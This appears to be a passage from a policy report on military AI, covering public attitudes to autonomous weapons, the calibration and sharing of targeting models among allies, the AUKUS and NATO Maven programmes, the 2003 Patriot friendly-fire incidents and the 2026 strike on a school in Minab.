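In every country, people were least comfortable with the system that destroys enemy units by itself, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Support for software that identifies targets was clearly higher, although such software can also contribute to a mistaken strike.

The allies differ by about one point on the autonomous system, from 3.89 in the United Kingdom to 4.87 in Spain, and by less on the other three uses. Differences between the nine countries account for only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support, so two people from the same country are likely to disagree nearly as much as two people from different ones. Small gaps in the table may reflect how people use a scale in different languages. Many respondents also felt unable to judge, and only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents rated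 all six uses.

Respondents to the same survey rated their agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Average agreement in the seven NATO countries was between 6.05 and 6.17 out of 7. Yet they gave middling scores to a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Some may have pictured it shooting down missiles, since it was called a defence system in the question. Others probably hold the principle sincerely but don't apply it to every case. Either way, a poll about the principle alone will greatly overstate opposition to particular weapons.

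People's views of AI in general best predicted their support for its military uses. Those who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive, and those who accepted the use of military force were somewhat more so. People who saw AI as risky were also slightly more supportive, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose these uses. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful don't want their country to be without it.

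Governments' positions do not follow these averages closely. Among the NATO countries surveyed, the Spanish public was the most accepting of the autonomous system, but Spain's delegation in Geneva defended the clause on predictability and explainability as a cornerstone of lawful use.

### Where the evidence is thin

The studies of behaviour and attitudes differ in ways that make it hard to combine them.

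| Study | Participants | What they decided | Time and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Whether an aircraft was friendly | 7 or 10 seconds; feedback only in practice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | The same | The same |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in a laboratory, 423 online | Whether to fire at a remembered target | No time limit on the answer; no feedback |
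| Henley | American, British and Canadian operators | Which battle plans to use | Simulated combat |
| Lushenko | Senior American officers | How far to trust a fictional system | A survey, with no task to perform |

Some results recur despite these differences. People who are unsure of their own answer are more willing to accept a machine's answer, and both officers and the public prefer AI that leaves a person some control. The cadets' results suggest that trained people are better at resisting bad advice, but the experiment needs repeating with experienced analysts and with civilians who can do the task equally well.

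The evidence on soldiers barely overlaps with the evidence on explanations. The cadets received no explanations, and the experiments by Bansal and Vasconcelos used product reviews, exam questions and mazes. These studies do not show that an explanation would help a trained analyst reject a false target. The case for requiring explanations therefore rests more on their use in investigation and repair, described in the previous section, than on proof that they improve decisions in combat.

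Researchers can also score most of these tasks against a right answer, but there is none when a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage. *Who is controlling whom?* describes a more suitable task, in which a drone carrying a bomb is flying towards a stadium and an AI recommends where to bring it down. Every option puts someone at risk, and the operator can accept the recommended site or choose another. Even when researchers can't say which choice was correct, they could use cases like this to see whether people notice facts the AI has left out.

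The experiments also leave long-term use untested. A session of ten or twelve trials cannot show whether an analyst becomes complacent after six months, or learns a program's weaknesses the way Wood's dog handlers learn a dog's. It also cannot show what happens when the supplier updates the model and those weaknesses change.

None of these studies measured how mixed-nation teams use the same AI output. The American, British and Canadian operators in Las Vegas took part in a coalition exercise, but Henley gives no results by country. Lushenko varied which other countries used the fictional technology, including France and Turkey, but that doesn't show how an officer would treat a target suggested by a French or Turkish model. A small change to the aircraft task could test this. Researchers could tell half of the participants that the algorithm belongs to an ally, give everyone the same advice,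 and compare how often the two groups follow it.

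## How allied forces connect AI systems, and what trials have shown

An officer can decide whether to trust an ally's AI only if its output arrives in a form that the officer's staff and software can use. Allies have made progress on this by running each other's models on drones and patrol aircraft, and NATO has bought a single program to bring its members' data together. But they have published very little about how well the combined systems perform.

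### What has to match

If a drone from nation A films a truck and A's model labels it a rocket launcher with 0.9 confidence, nation B's headquarters can use the label only if several things match.

1. Network access. A's drone reports to a national network, which is usually classified. A gateway has to pass the label to the coalition's network but hold back whatever B may not see.
2. Data format. B's software has to recognise which part of the message is the position, which is the time and which is the label.
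3. Meaning of the label. A may call any truck with launch tubes a rocket launcher, while B uses the term only for purpose-built vehicles. They need shared definitions, preferably with pictures of borderline cases.
4. Confidence scale. B has to know how often A's model is right when it gives a score of 0.9.
5. Model version. The message has to identify the version, because retraining can change what the score means.
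6. Permission to see the evidence. An officer who doubts the label needs A's consent to look at the footage and, under the third-party rule, to pass it on.

People usually notice a broken connection or an unreadable message. A label or score that two nations define differently is more dangerous, because the message still arrives and the map shows, for example, a rocket launcher, so nobody has a reason to question it.

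### Two meanings of 0.9

Suppose B has a drone over the truck too, and its model also gives the truck a score of 0.9. Both nations tested their models on a set of vehicles, half of which were launchers. A's engineers calibrated their model, so 90 of every 100 vehicles scored at 0.9 were launchers. B shares its neural network's raw output, and only 60 of every 100 vehicles with that score were launchers. Raw outputs are often overconfident in this way.

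Software at the coalition's headquarters might combine the two scores. A 90 percent chance means odds of 9 to 1. If launchers are as common as in the tests and the models make their mistakes independently, the software can multiply the odds to get 81 to 1, or about 98.8 percent. But B's score corresponds to odds of only 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so the correct result is 13.5 to 1, or about 93.1 percent. The chance that the truck is not a launcher is therefore 6.9 percent, nearly six times the 1.2 percent that the officer's screen implies.

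B can solve this by sending a table that converts its raw scores into measured success rates. The table is valid only for one version of the model, in conditions like those of the test.

The assumption that the models err independently is harder to fix. If both nations trained their models on the same pictures, both models may mistake the same farm trailer for a launcher. If B copied A's model and ran it on similar footage, B's score would add almost no information. Agreement between allies' systems is therefore weaker evidence when the allies share data and models.

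### NATO's catalogue and Federated Mission Networking

NATO lists its technical standards in a catalogue called the NATO Interoperability Standards and Profiles. Project teams use it to choose standards for communications and for command-and-control systems. The catalogue also supports Federated Mission Networking, the framework allies use to connect their networks for an operation.

In a federation, each country runs its own networks but follows common rules for connecting them. Posey and Stenzel describe how NATO develops these rules in "spirals", set periods that each have a specified degree of interoperability. Every year, allies test their systems against the requirements at an exercise called CWIX. The aim is "day zero interoperability", which means that forces can work together from the start of an operation instead of spending its first weeks connecting their computers.

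This work addresses network access and data formats, and helps with permissions. Posey and Stenzel expect national caveats to force some data through "gates" in shared cloud storage, while other data flows freely. They treat Federated Mission Networking as proof that technical interoperability is achievable.

They are less satisfied with the state of AI standards, and in 2024 they urged NATO to develop practical data standards for machine learning so that different countries' data would use the same formats, vocabulary and measurements. There is little public evidence that the catalogue or the spirals yet specify how to calibrate a confidence score, or require a message to name the model version that produced a label.

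SAPIENT, a British standard, covers part of the gap by specifying how AI algorithms on different sensors work together and share data. According to the UK government's *AI and data science*, the Ministry of Defence has adopted it after an evaluation in multinational NATO trials, and the British Standards Institution has published it as BSI Flex 335. A standard like this can get a score from one country's camera to another country's screen, but it can't ensure that the score is right as often as the receiver assumes.

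CSIS points out that NATO has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards, so it could not force members to follow a complete standard even if it had one. CSIS also recommends data sets tailored to particular uses, which NATO's Data and AI Review Board could coordinate. A common set of test images would be a simple way to deal with a score of 0.9 meaning different things in two allies' models. Each ally could run its own model on the images and publish how often it was right at each score, without handing over the model.

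### Sharing data, models or only outputs

Allies can share the data used to train a model, the model itself or just its outputs. They have tried all three, often in combination.

Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained AI solely on American operational data, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The main argument for sharing data is that allies can fill gaps in each other's data sets. Norway, for example, probably has pictures of snowy forest that an American data set lacks. But shared footage can show an ally what a sensor can see, where it was flying and what its owner was interested in.

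Sharing a model reveals less about individual missions, although specialists can sometimes extract traces of the training data from it. It also lets the ally test the model, since B can run A's model on its own pictures and measure the errors in its own terrain. The UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* describes a case of model sharing from 2023, when American maritime patrol aircraft first used British algorithms to process data. However, an enemy who captures an aircraft or drone carrying the model may be able to study it too.

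A force that shares only its AI system's outputs protects the most secrets but gives its ally the least to check. Dutch officers had a similar arrangement, without AI, during the campaign against Islamic State, when they received restricted target files.

| What A shares | What this reveals | What explanation B can get |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sensor quality, places and interests | What the model learned from, but not how it reached an output, unless B also has the model |
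| The model | Its abilities and weaknesses, and perhaps traces of the data | B can test the model and produce its own attributions, but may not learn why the model acquired a fault |
| Only outputs | The target and the fact that A was watching it | Whatever A attaches, such as a score or a heat map, which B cannot verify |

A could also keep the model on its own computers but let B submit pictures and see the scores, a compromise between sharing the model and sharing only its outputs. B could then measure error rates and test what affects a score without holding the model. A would probably limit the number of pictures, since unlimited testing would also show B how to fool the model or build a copy. For most allies this seems better than sharing only outputs, provided that A keeps every version it has used. Otherwise B may be testing a version that differs greatly from the one used in an earlier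 strike.

### Judging a partner's unfamiliar system

A soldier may have to use an ally's system at short notice, without the time Wood's dog handlers have to learn their dogs' habits. Researchers in Britain and the United States, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, have worked on this problem. They call their subject coalition situational understanding, which means working out what is happening, and what may happen next, using people, sensors and software from several countries.

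Preece and Cerutti argue that people and machines working together need a minimum common language that can express uncertainty. A neural network should output a measure of uncertainty with each label, so that the person or program receiving it can take that uncertainty into account. Otherwise, systems that later receive a weak detection from one country's camera can treat it as fact.

It also helps to know the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the sensor data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If dust blurs the truck, a second look may settle the question. If the model was trained on very few trucks of this kind, a sharper picture won't help much, and the soldier should ask a person or consult a different model.

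In *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (2020), Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues describe software they built to try out these ideas. The software's map marks each sensor with its owner's flag, British or American. Events appear as coloured circles. Red means a strong belief that something significant is happening, amber a medium belief, yellow a weak one, and blue that the event is not significant.

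In their main example, the software detects a shooting in a city from video and sound. It highlights the gunman rather than a passer-by, and indicates that the video mattered more than the sound. A soldier can check this at a glance. Being easy to check is also what made explanations useful in the maze experiments in the previous section. The software can also combine simple events into a complex one using written rules that people can read.

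The colours are easier to read than the two 0.9s but have the same weakness. Red is useful only if "strong" means the same for a British detector as for an American one, and the soldier can't tell from the flags whether it does.

So far, the platform has served only as the display for two demonstrations, which processed real video and sound recorded at live exercises. Barrett-Powell and colleagues planned experiments with people to measure whether layered explanations help improvised coalition teams, but their paper contains no results from them. It shows that engineers can put ownership, uncertainty and explanation on one screen, not that a British soldier who sees them will reject more of an American system's mistakes.

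### From a shared toolbox to AUKUS

Explanation received more attention in some early field trials than later publicity suggests. In November 2022, a team of 30 British and American specialists took a jointly developed "AI toolbox" to an exercise at Fort Irwin in California. According to the UK government's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*, the toolbox combined data from both countries' ground vehicles and drones, and let the team label the data and retrain models on computers in the field.

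The team also wrote model cards, which are short descriptions of each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. Users could use them to choose an algorithm and to understand the risk of applying it to another purpose. A model card won't show why a particular truck scored 0.9, but an ally may learn from it that the model was trained without any examples of snow.

Four weeks later, some of the team went to Salisbury Plain in England. They put the shared algorithms on a swarm of British drones, retrained them at a ground station and updated the model while the drones were in the air.

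Australia then joined through AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first "pillar" will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI. The partners held their first trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon in England in April 2023. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023), they retrained models in flight and exchanged them between the three nations' drones. The British Ministry of Defence told Forces News that the partners also quickly updated joint models to include new targets (*World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*).

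Later that year, the partners tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) reported that the vehicles had to complete their missions and stay connected in a contested environment. In 2024, at the American exercise Project Convergence, drones from all three countries flew in the same airspace and looked for targets for simulated strikes. A joint AI team retrained the models and loaded them onto the drones. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes the exchange of data and control as "seamless". It also promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control", but does not specify what the operator could see or how long they had to refuse a target.

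The trials have since become more ambitious. The Australian Department of Defence lists several:

- In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast.
- In July 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to analyse data from all three nations' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines.
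- At the same exercise, headquarters staff directed autonomous aircraft, vehicles and vessels from the three countries against a mock amphibious landing.
- In March 2026, a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain exchanged mission data and sensor information between national systems in near real time.

*AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (Royal Navy, 2026) set out a plan to work towards a joint fleet of uncrewed systems with a shared approach to command-and-control software. Further sea trials followed, including one off southern California in October (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). Japan has also taken part, and at an exercise there Australian, Japanese and American personnel showed that their autonomous maritime systems could work together (Australian Defence Magazine, *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous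 maritime systems*, 2026).

Retraining in flight makes an ally's outputs harder to interpret. While an update spreads through a swarm, two drones may be running different versions, so their scores may not mean the same thing. Teaching a model to recognise a new vehicle can also make it worse at recognising the old ones. The joint team would have to test for this before each update, but a team rushing to add a new target mid-mission has an incentive to skip the test.

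### Demonstrations and measurements

The governments' public accounts of these trials show what the partners did, but not how well they did it. They contain almost no performance figures, although in most cases it is easy to think of one that would help.

| Trial | What the partners demonstrated | What a measurement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, 2023 | Retraining models in flight and exchanging them | Error rates before and after, for old and new targets |
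| Project Convergence, 2024 | Three nations' drones finding targets together | Missed targets and false alarms |
| Jervis Bay and the US coast, 2024 | Control of each other's systems across an ocean | Delays and lost connections |
| P-8A aircraft, 2025 | Joint analysis of sonobuoy data | Minutes saved and false contacts, compared with a crew working alone |
| Salisbury Plain, 2026 | A shared command hub | How many messages arrived, and how many staff understood correctly |

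The P-8A trial comes closest to reporting a result. The Australian Department of Defence says that the algorithms let forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it doesn't say how much faster. An algorithm could also be faster because it raises more false alarms. The partners may well have the figures and keep them secret because they would help an enemy. In that case, outsiders, including allies outside the partnership, have to take the claim on trust.

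Trials don't necessarily lead to usable equipment. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argues that the partners should start with a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or better interoperability would solve it, and aim their experiments at whatever gap remains. He would judge success by performance against agreed requirements and by how quickly equipment enters service, not by the number of demonstrations. Following this sensible advice would also require the partners to write down what counts as a failure.

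Good results in a trial would be limited evidence of how a system performs in combat. The organisers know which vehicles are on the range and have specialists nearby to fix the software. They can jam communications, but they choose when and how. A real enemy would hide launchers among farm trucks and change its methods once it learned what the models detect. Simulated strikes kill nobody, so the people approving them are under less pressure, and the organisers may not record a strike on the wrong truck as a mistake.

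Trials also include too few runs to reveal rare failures. A system that fails in one mission out of ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trial missions without a failure (0.9^30). The trials don't resemble combat, but even if they did, a perfect record in 30 of them couldn't confidently rule out a failure rate of just under one in ten.

AUKUS is also an unusually easy coalition to connect, because its members share a language and all belong to the Five Eyes. Even if they can exchange models, NATO's 32 members may not be able to. A failure would be more informative, since a connection that fails between close partners with months to prepare is unlikely to work in wartime.

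### NATO's version of Maven

NATO took a different approach in its own headquarters and bought one program for everyone to use. The program, Maven Smart System, is made by the American data company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. NATO finished buying its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), published by NCIA, the NATO agency that made the purchase, lists the system's uses as targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. The software uses several kinds of AI, including large language models.

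*NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025) notes that NATO members have long had incompatible radios and even fuel nozzles that don't fit each other's tanks. Maven was originally meant to connect separate databases within the American armed forces. It appeals to the alliance because officers from different countries who look at the same screen don't have to translate between their own systems at headquarters.

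NATO bought Maven in only six months, which is very fast for the alliance. A representative of its military headquarters told Janes that one reason was the lack of a competition, and also said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. NATO's Admiral Pierre Vandier later defended the choice, saying Palantir had "no real competitor" that could deliver quickly enough, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. That may be true, but buyers usually test such claims by holding a competition.

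NATO began training exercise staff to use the software in August 2025, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). The most detailed public account of progress comes from Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force. He told a conference in Brussels in June 2026 that the team had connected 15 systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. He said military staff had built almost 50 applications on the platform, and he expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. He also said the software had the alliance's most advanced controls over who may see what.

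These figures measure activity and come from the person in charge of the programme. The team also got approval in record time to run the software on NATO's secure network, but such approval concerns security, not accuracy. Vice Admiral Morley, a deputy commander, was less enthusiastic, telling Janes in March 2026 that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. Morley also warned that staff needed to be careful about how they entered and extracted data. American forces have used Maven in the war with Iran, but that doesn't show how it would work with 32 nations' data and caveats.

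A common platform handles network access and data formats well and can enforce permissions, but it doesn't automatically give labels and scores a common meaning. If a German team and an Italian team each build an application that reports confidence, both can display 0.9 on the same map, but the two scores may have different meanings. The shared screen may even make this worse, because officers will reasonably assume that numbers in one program are comparable. NATO could require every application to show how it calculated its scores and which model version it used. That would be much easier with 50 applications than with several hundred.

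David also said the task force was moving to "connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would link one country's sensors to another country's weapons. The more of that chain runs through Maven, the more each ally's control over its own attacks will depend on what the software shows its national representative.

### Relying on American software

Many European governments now worry about depending on one American company, Palantir, for military software. The German Marshall Fund (2026) attributes the change partly to volatile US foreign policy and notes that Europeans increasingly see control over data and digital infrastructure as part of sovereignty. *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor* (Desmarais, 2026) and *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post)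 describe very different national responses. Poland, by contrast, has signed a contract for Palantir's Maven (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poland | Signed a contract for Maven in November |
| United Kingdom | Has a three-year, £240 million defence contract with Palantir |
| Denmark | Has a seven-year deal that includes Maven, but is looking for local replacements |
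| Netherlands | Uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years |
| Germany | Has left Palantir off its shortlist for a military data platform |
| France | Is building its own system, Arcadia, for use in the field by mid-2027 |

Palantir says that neither it nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven, according to Seyfferth's *Palantir versichert Europa* (2026). Even if this is correct, allies would still depend on suppliers for repairs, security updates and newer models. The United States has already restricted foreign access to some advanced AI models, according to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*. An ally could therefore keep a working copy of Maven but be left with older models whose scores no longer match those of the American version.

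Germany mainly objects to giving a company's staff access to its national database. Thomas Daum, who heads the country's military cyber forces, said this was "simply inconceivable" at the moment. Switching to a European supplier wouldn't remove the problem, because its engineers might also want access, but German law would be easier to enforce against them.

The alternatives to Palantir are less mature. An anonymous source told Reuters that Germany's options would not match Palantir but should meet about 80 percent of the armed forces' needs within a year. That figure is hard to interpret without a list of those needs. NATO's top commander, an American general, told Reuters that no other product could combine such varied data as flexibly. France and Germany agreed in July to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from Arcadia (Stanciuc (2026), in *France and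 Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military*). France tried Arcadia during a NATO exercise in June, but no performance figures seem to have been published.

Buying European software could give a government more power to demand test results, keep old versions and examine the model, if officials put those rights in the contract, but it wouldn't make the model's outputs any easier to explain. It would also be likely to make interoperability harder. The British contract requires Palantir's software to work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, which is easy when everyone has the same supplier. If Poland uses Maven, France uses Arcadia and Germany chooses something else, they will have to agree again on formats, labels and confidence scales.

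A second AI system could be a useful check on the first. If the Polish and American armies run the same model, a Polish officer who confirms an American target may only be repeating the model's mistake. A French officer with a separately trained model could give an independent opinion, as long as the two systems can exchange results and each country knows what a confidence score of 0.9 means in the other's system.

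## What the record of systems used in war shows

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot was highly automated but did not use AI in the modern sense. But the inquiries that followed give the fullest public account of operators who saw a system's output but not the basis for it, had little time to reject it and lacked information that their allies had. Public evidence on newer systems consists mostly of press reports and official denials.

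### The Tornado

The Patriot's main role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from a mission began its descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew then saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them.

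The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had three chances to discover the mistake.

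1. They sent a coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as a friend. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The board thought a power failure was the likeliest reason, and such a failure might not have shown up in the cockpit.
2. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
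3. Other units had a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's study of the human errors involved, but the board's figure is probably more reliable because the board had witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions the Tornado in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

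The aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited a little longer, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

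Patriot screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A useful explanation could have been as short as "descending towards you, no reply in Mode 4, Mode 1 not checked". The last item would have shown the crew that the aircraft's failure to reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. They could have read this explanation in a minute, but perhaps not in ten seconds. They might still have fired, since their training had not covered false alarms.

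### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. This safeguard may have contributed to the second shootdown, on 2 April.

Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that electromagnetic interference with the radar caused a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile at the expected location, locked on to an F/A-18 flying nearby and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

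Central Command's public summary gives a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered two launches. The accounts may be partly compatible, since Hawley thinks the order to bring launchers to ready amounted to an order to fire, but they differ on whether anyone intended to fire.

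The difference matters for human control because, if Central Command is right, people made a bad decision on false information, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire, even though a person was in charge and had been given an extra opportunity to stop the attack. Hawley knows the system better and had read the classified inquiries, so Hawley's account deserves to be taken seriously, although it comes from one expert writing 14 years later.

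According to Central Command's summary, a second battery also reported a missile, and each report made the operators more confident in the other. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it appeared. Agreement between allies' models that share training data is weaker confirmation for the same reason.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order. A Central Command spokeswoman said that nobody would be punished. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. This makes the officer a plausible example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

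### What changed on the Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the Patriot's operating procedures had been designed for heavy missile attacks, not for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

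Even a very low error rate can be dangerous in those conditions. A system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. If it also raised nine correct alarms, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Two of the 11 actual engagements by American batteries hit friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that American air-defence systems were a long way from routinely sharing data. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Britain decided to check each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and to make the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

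The US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes recurred in tests, especially when operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

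Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot system could misclassify aircraft. Engineers and testers could have explained these failures, but crews did not learn about them in training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

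Identifying friendly aircraft remains difficult. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, though nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

### How Maven produces a target

The Maven Smart System, the American software that NATO bought a version of in 2025, does far more of the targeting than the Patriot did. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) lists satellite and drone images, radar data and intelligence reports among its inputs. Image-recognition models search the images for possible targets. The software then suggests weapons to use against them and lets staff click through the remaining steps, according to TechYes's account of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Semafor reports that this reduces hours or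 days of work to minutes.

An official told Manson that Maven had let American forces go from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that large language models could raise this to 5,000. These figures do not show how many of the targets are correct. Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to the 2026 war.

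A program that is less accurate than an analyst can still be very useful if it searches far more images and people check what it finds. But the number of people checking has to grow with the number of targets. If a proper check took two hours of staff time, 100 targets a day would occupy 25 people on eight-hour shifts, and 1,000 targets would occupy 250.

Central Command first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, when American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's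 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

That first day works out at one target every 86 seconds, but each decision may have taken longer, because many teams work at once and staff can approve fixed targets long before a war starts. The public does not know how many of the 1,000 targets came from Maven's own searches, how many were on older lists, or how long anyone spent on each.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News. Iran's envoy to the UN alleged that AI from Palantir and Anthropic had selected some 2,000 targets in four days (NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026)). Both men represent parties to the war, but their statements could both be true, because a person can approve a target that software selected.

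### The school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International USA says 156 people died, 120 of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. Video and missile fragments point to American Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. An analysis of satellite images in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to a New York Times report summarised by Gizmodo.

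At least one American analyst apparently knew the building was a school. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, reports that targeting staff missed a note identifying it as one because the relevant databases were not connected. The agency was late in moving from its old target database to a new one.

Fewer people were available to catch the mistake. The Pentagon had teams that helped commanders confirm that targets were military and compile no-strike lists, which include schools. Defence Secretary Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. It was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments (The Intercept, 2026).

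Explaining Maven's outputs better would probably not have saved the school. Even a clear and perfectly faithful explanation would have been that the building was on the list because an official database listed it as a military site, and that information had been out of date for about ten years. The officers needed traceability and data sharing, so that they could know when someone had last checked the entry and see their colleague's note.

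The enemy does not seem to have rushed the staff either. A Patriot crew has to decide before a missile lands, but the school was a fixed target, and the United States chose when to start the war. Staff may still have been rushed if commanders wanted a thousand targets ready by a certain date. Semafor's reporting suggests that extra time alone would not have been enough. Reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless they compared old and new satellite images. Dutch officers had a similar problem in the campaign against Islamic State, but the information they lacked was held by an ally, whereas the American government already had the information about Minab.

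### Whether AI contributed to the strike

In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike on the Iranian school and that human error probably had. Semafor's sources also blamed people. But by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline goes further than Bloomberg's reporting, in which AI is one of several factors.

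Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because software can process a wrong database entry exactly as its makers intended while the people using it check less than they would have otherwise. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that, in the war generally, the systems largely did what they were programmed to do and people may have been unable to keep up.

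The reported sequence of events supports that explanation better than the idea that an AI model mistook a school for a naval base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, but testing it requires knowing what Maven displayed for this target, who looked at it and for how long, and nobody has published that information. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean that staff trusted a recommendation, that they skipped a check they thought the software had done, or only that there were too many targets.

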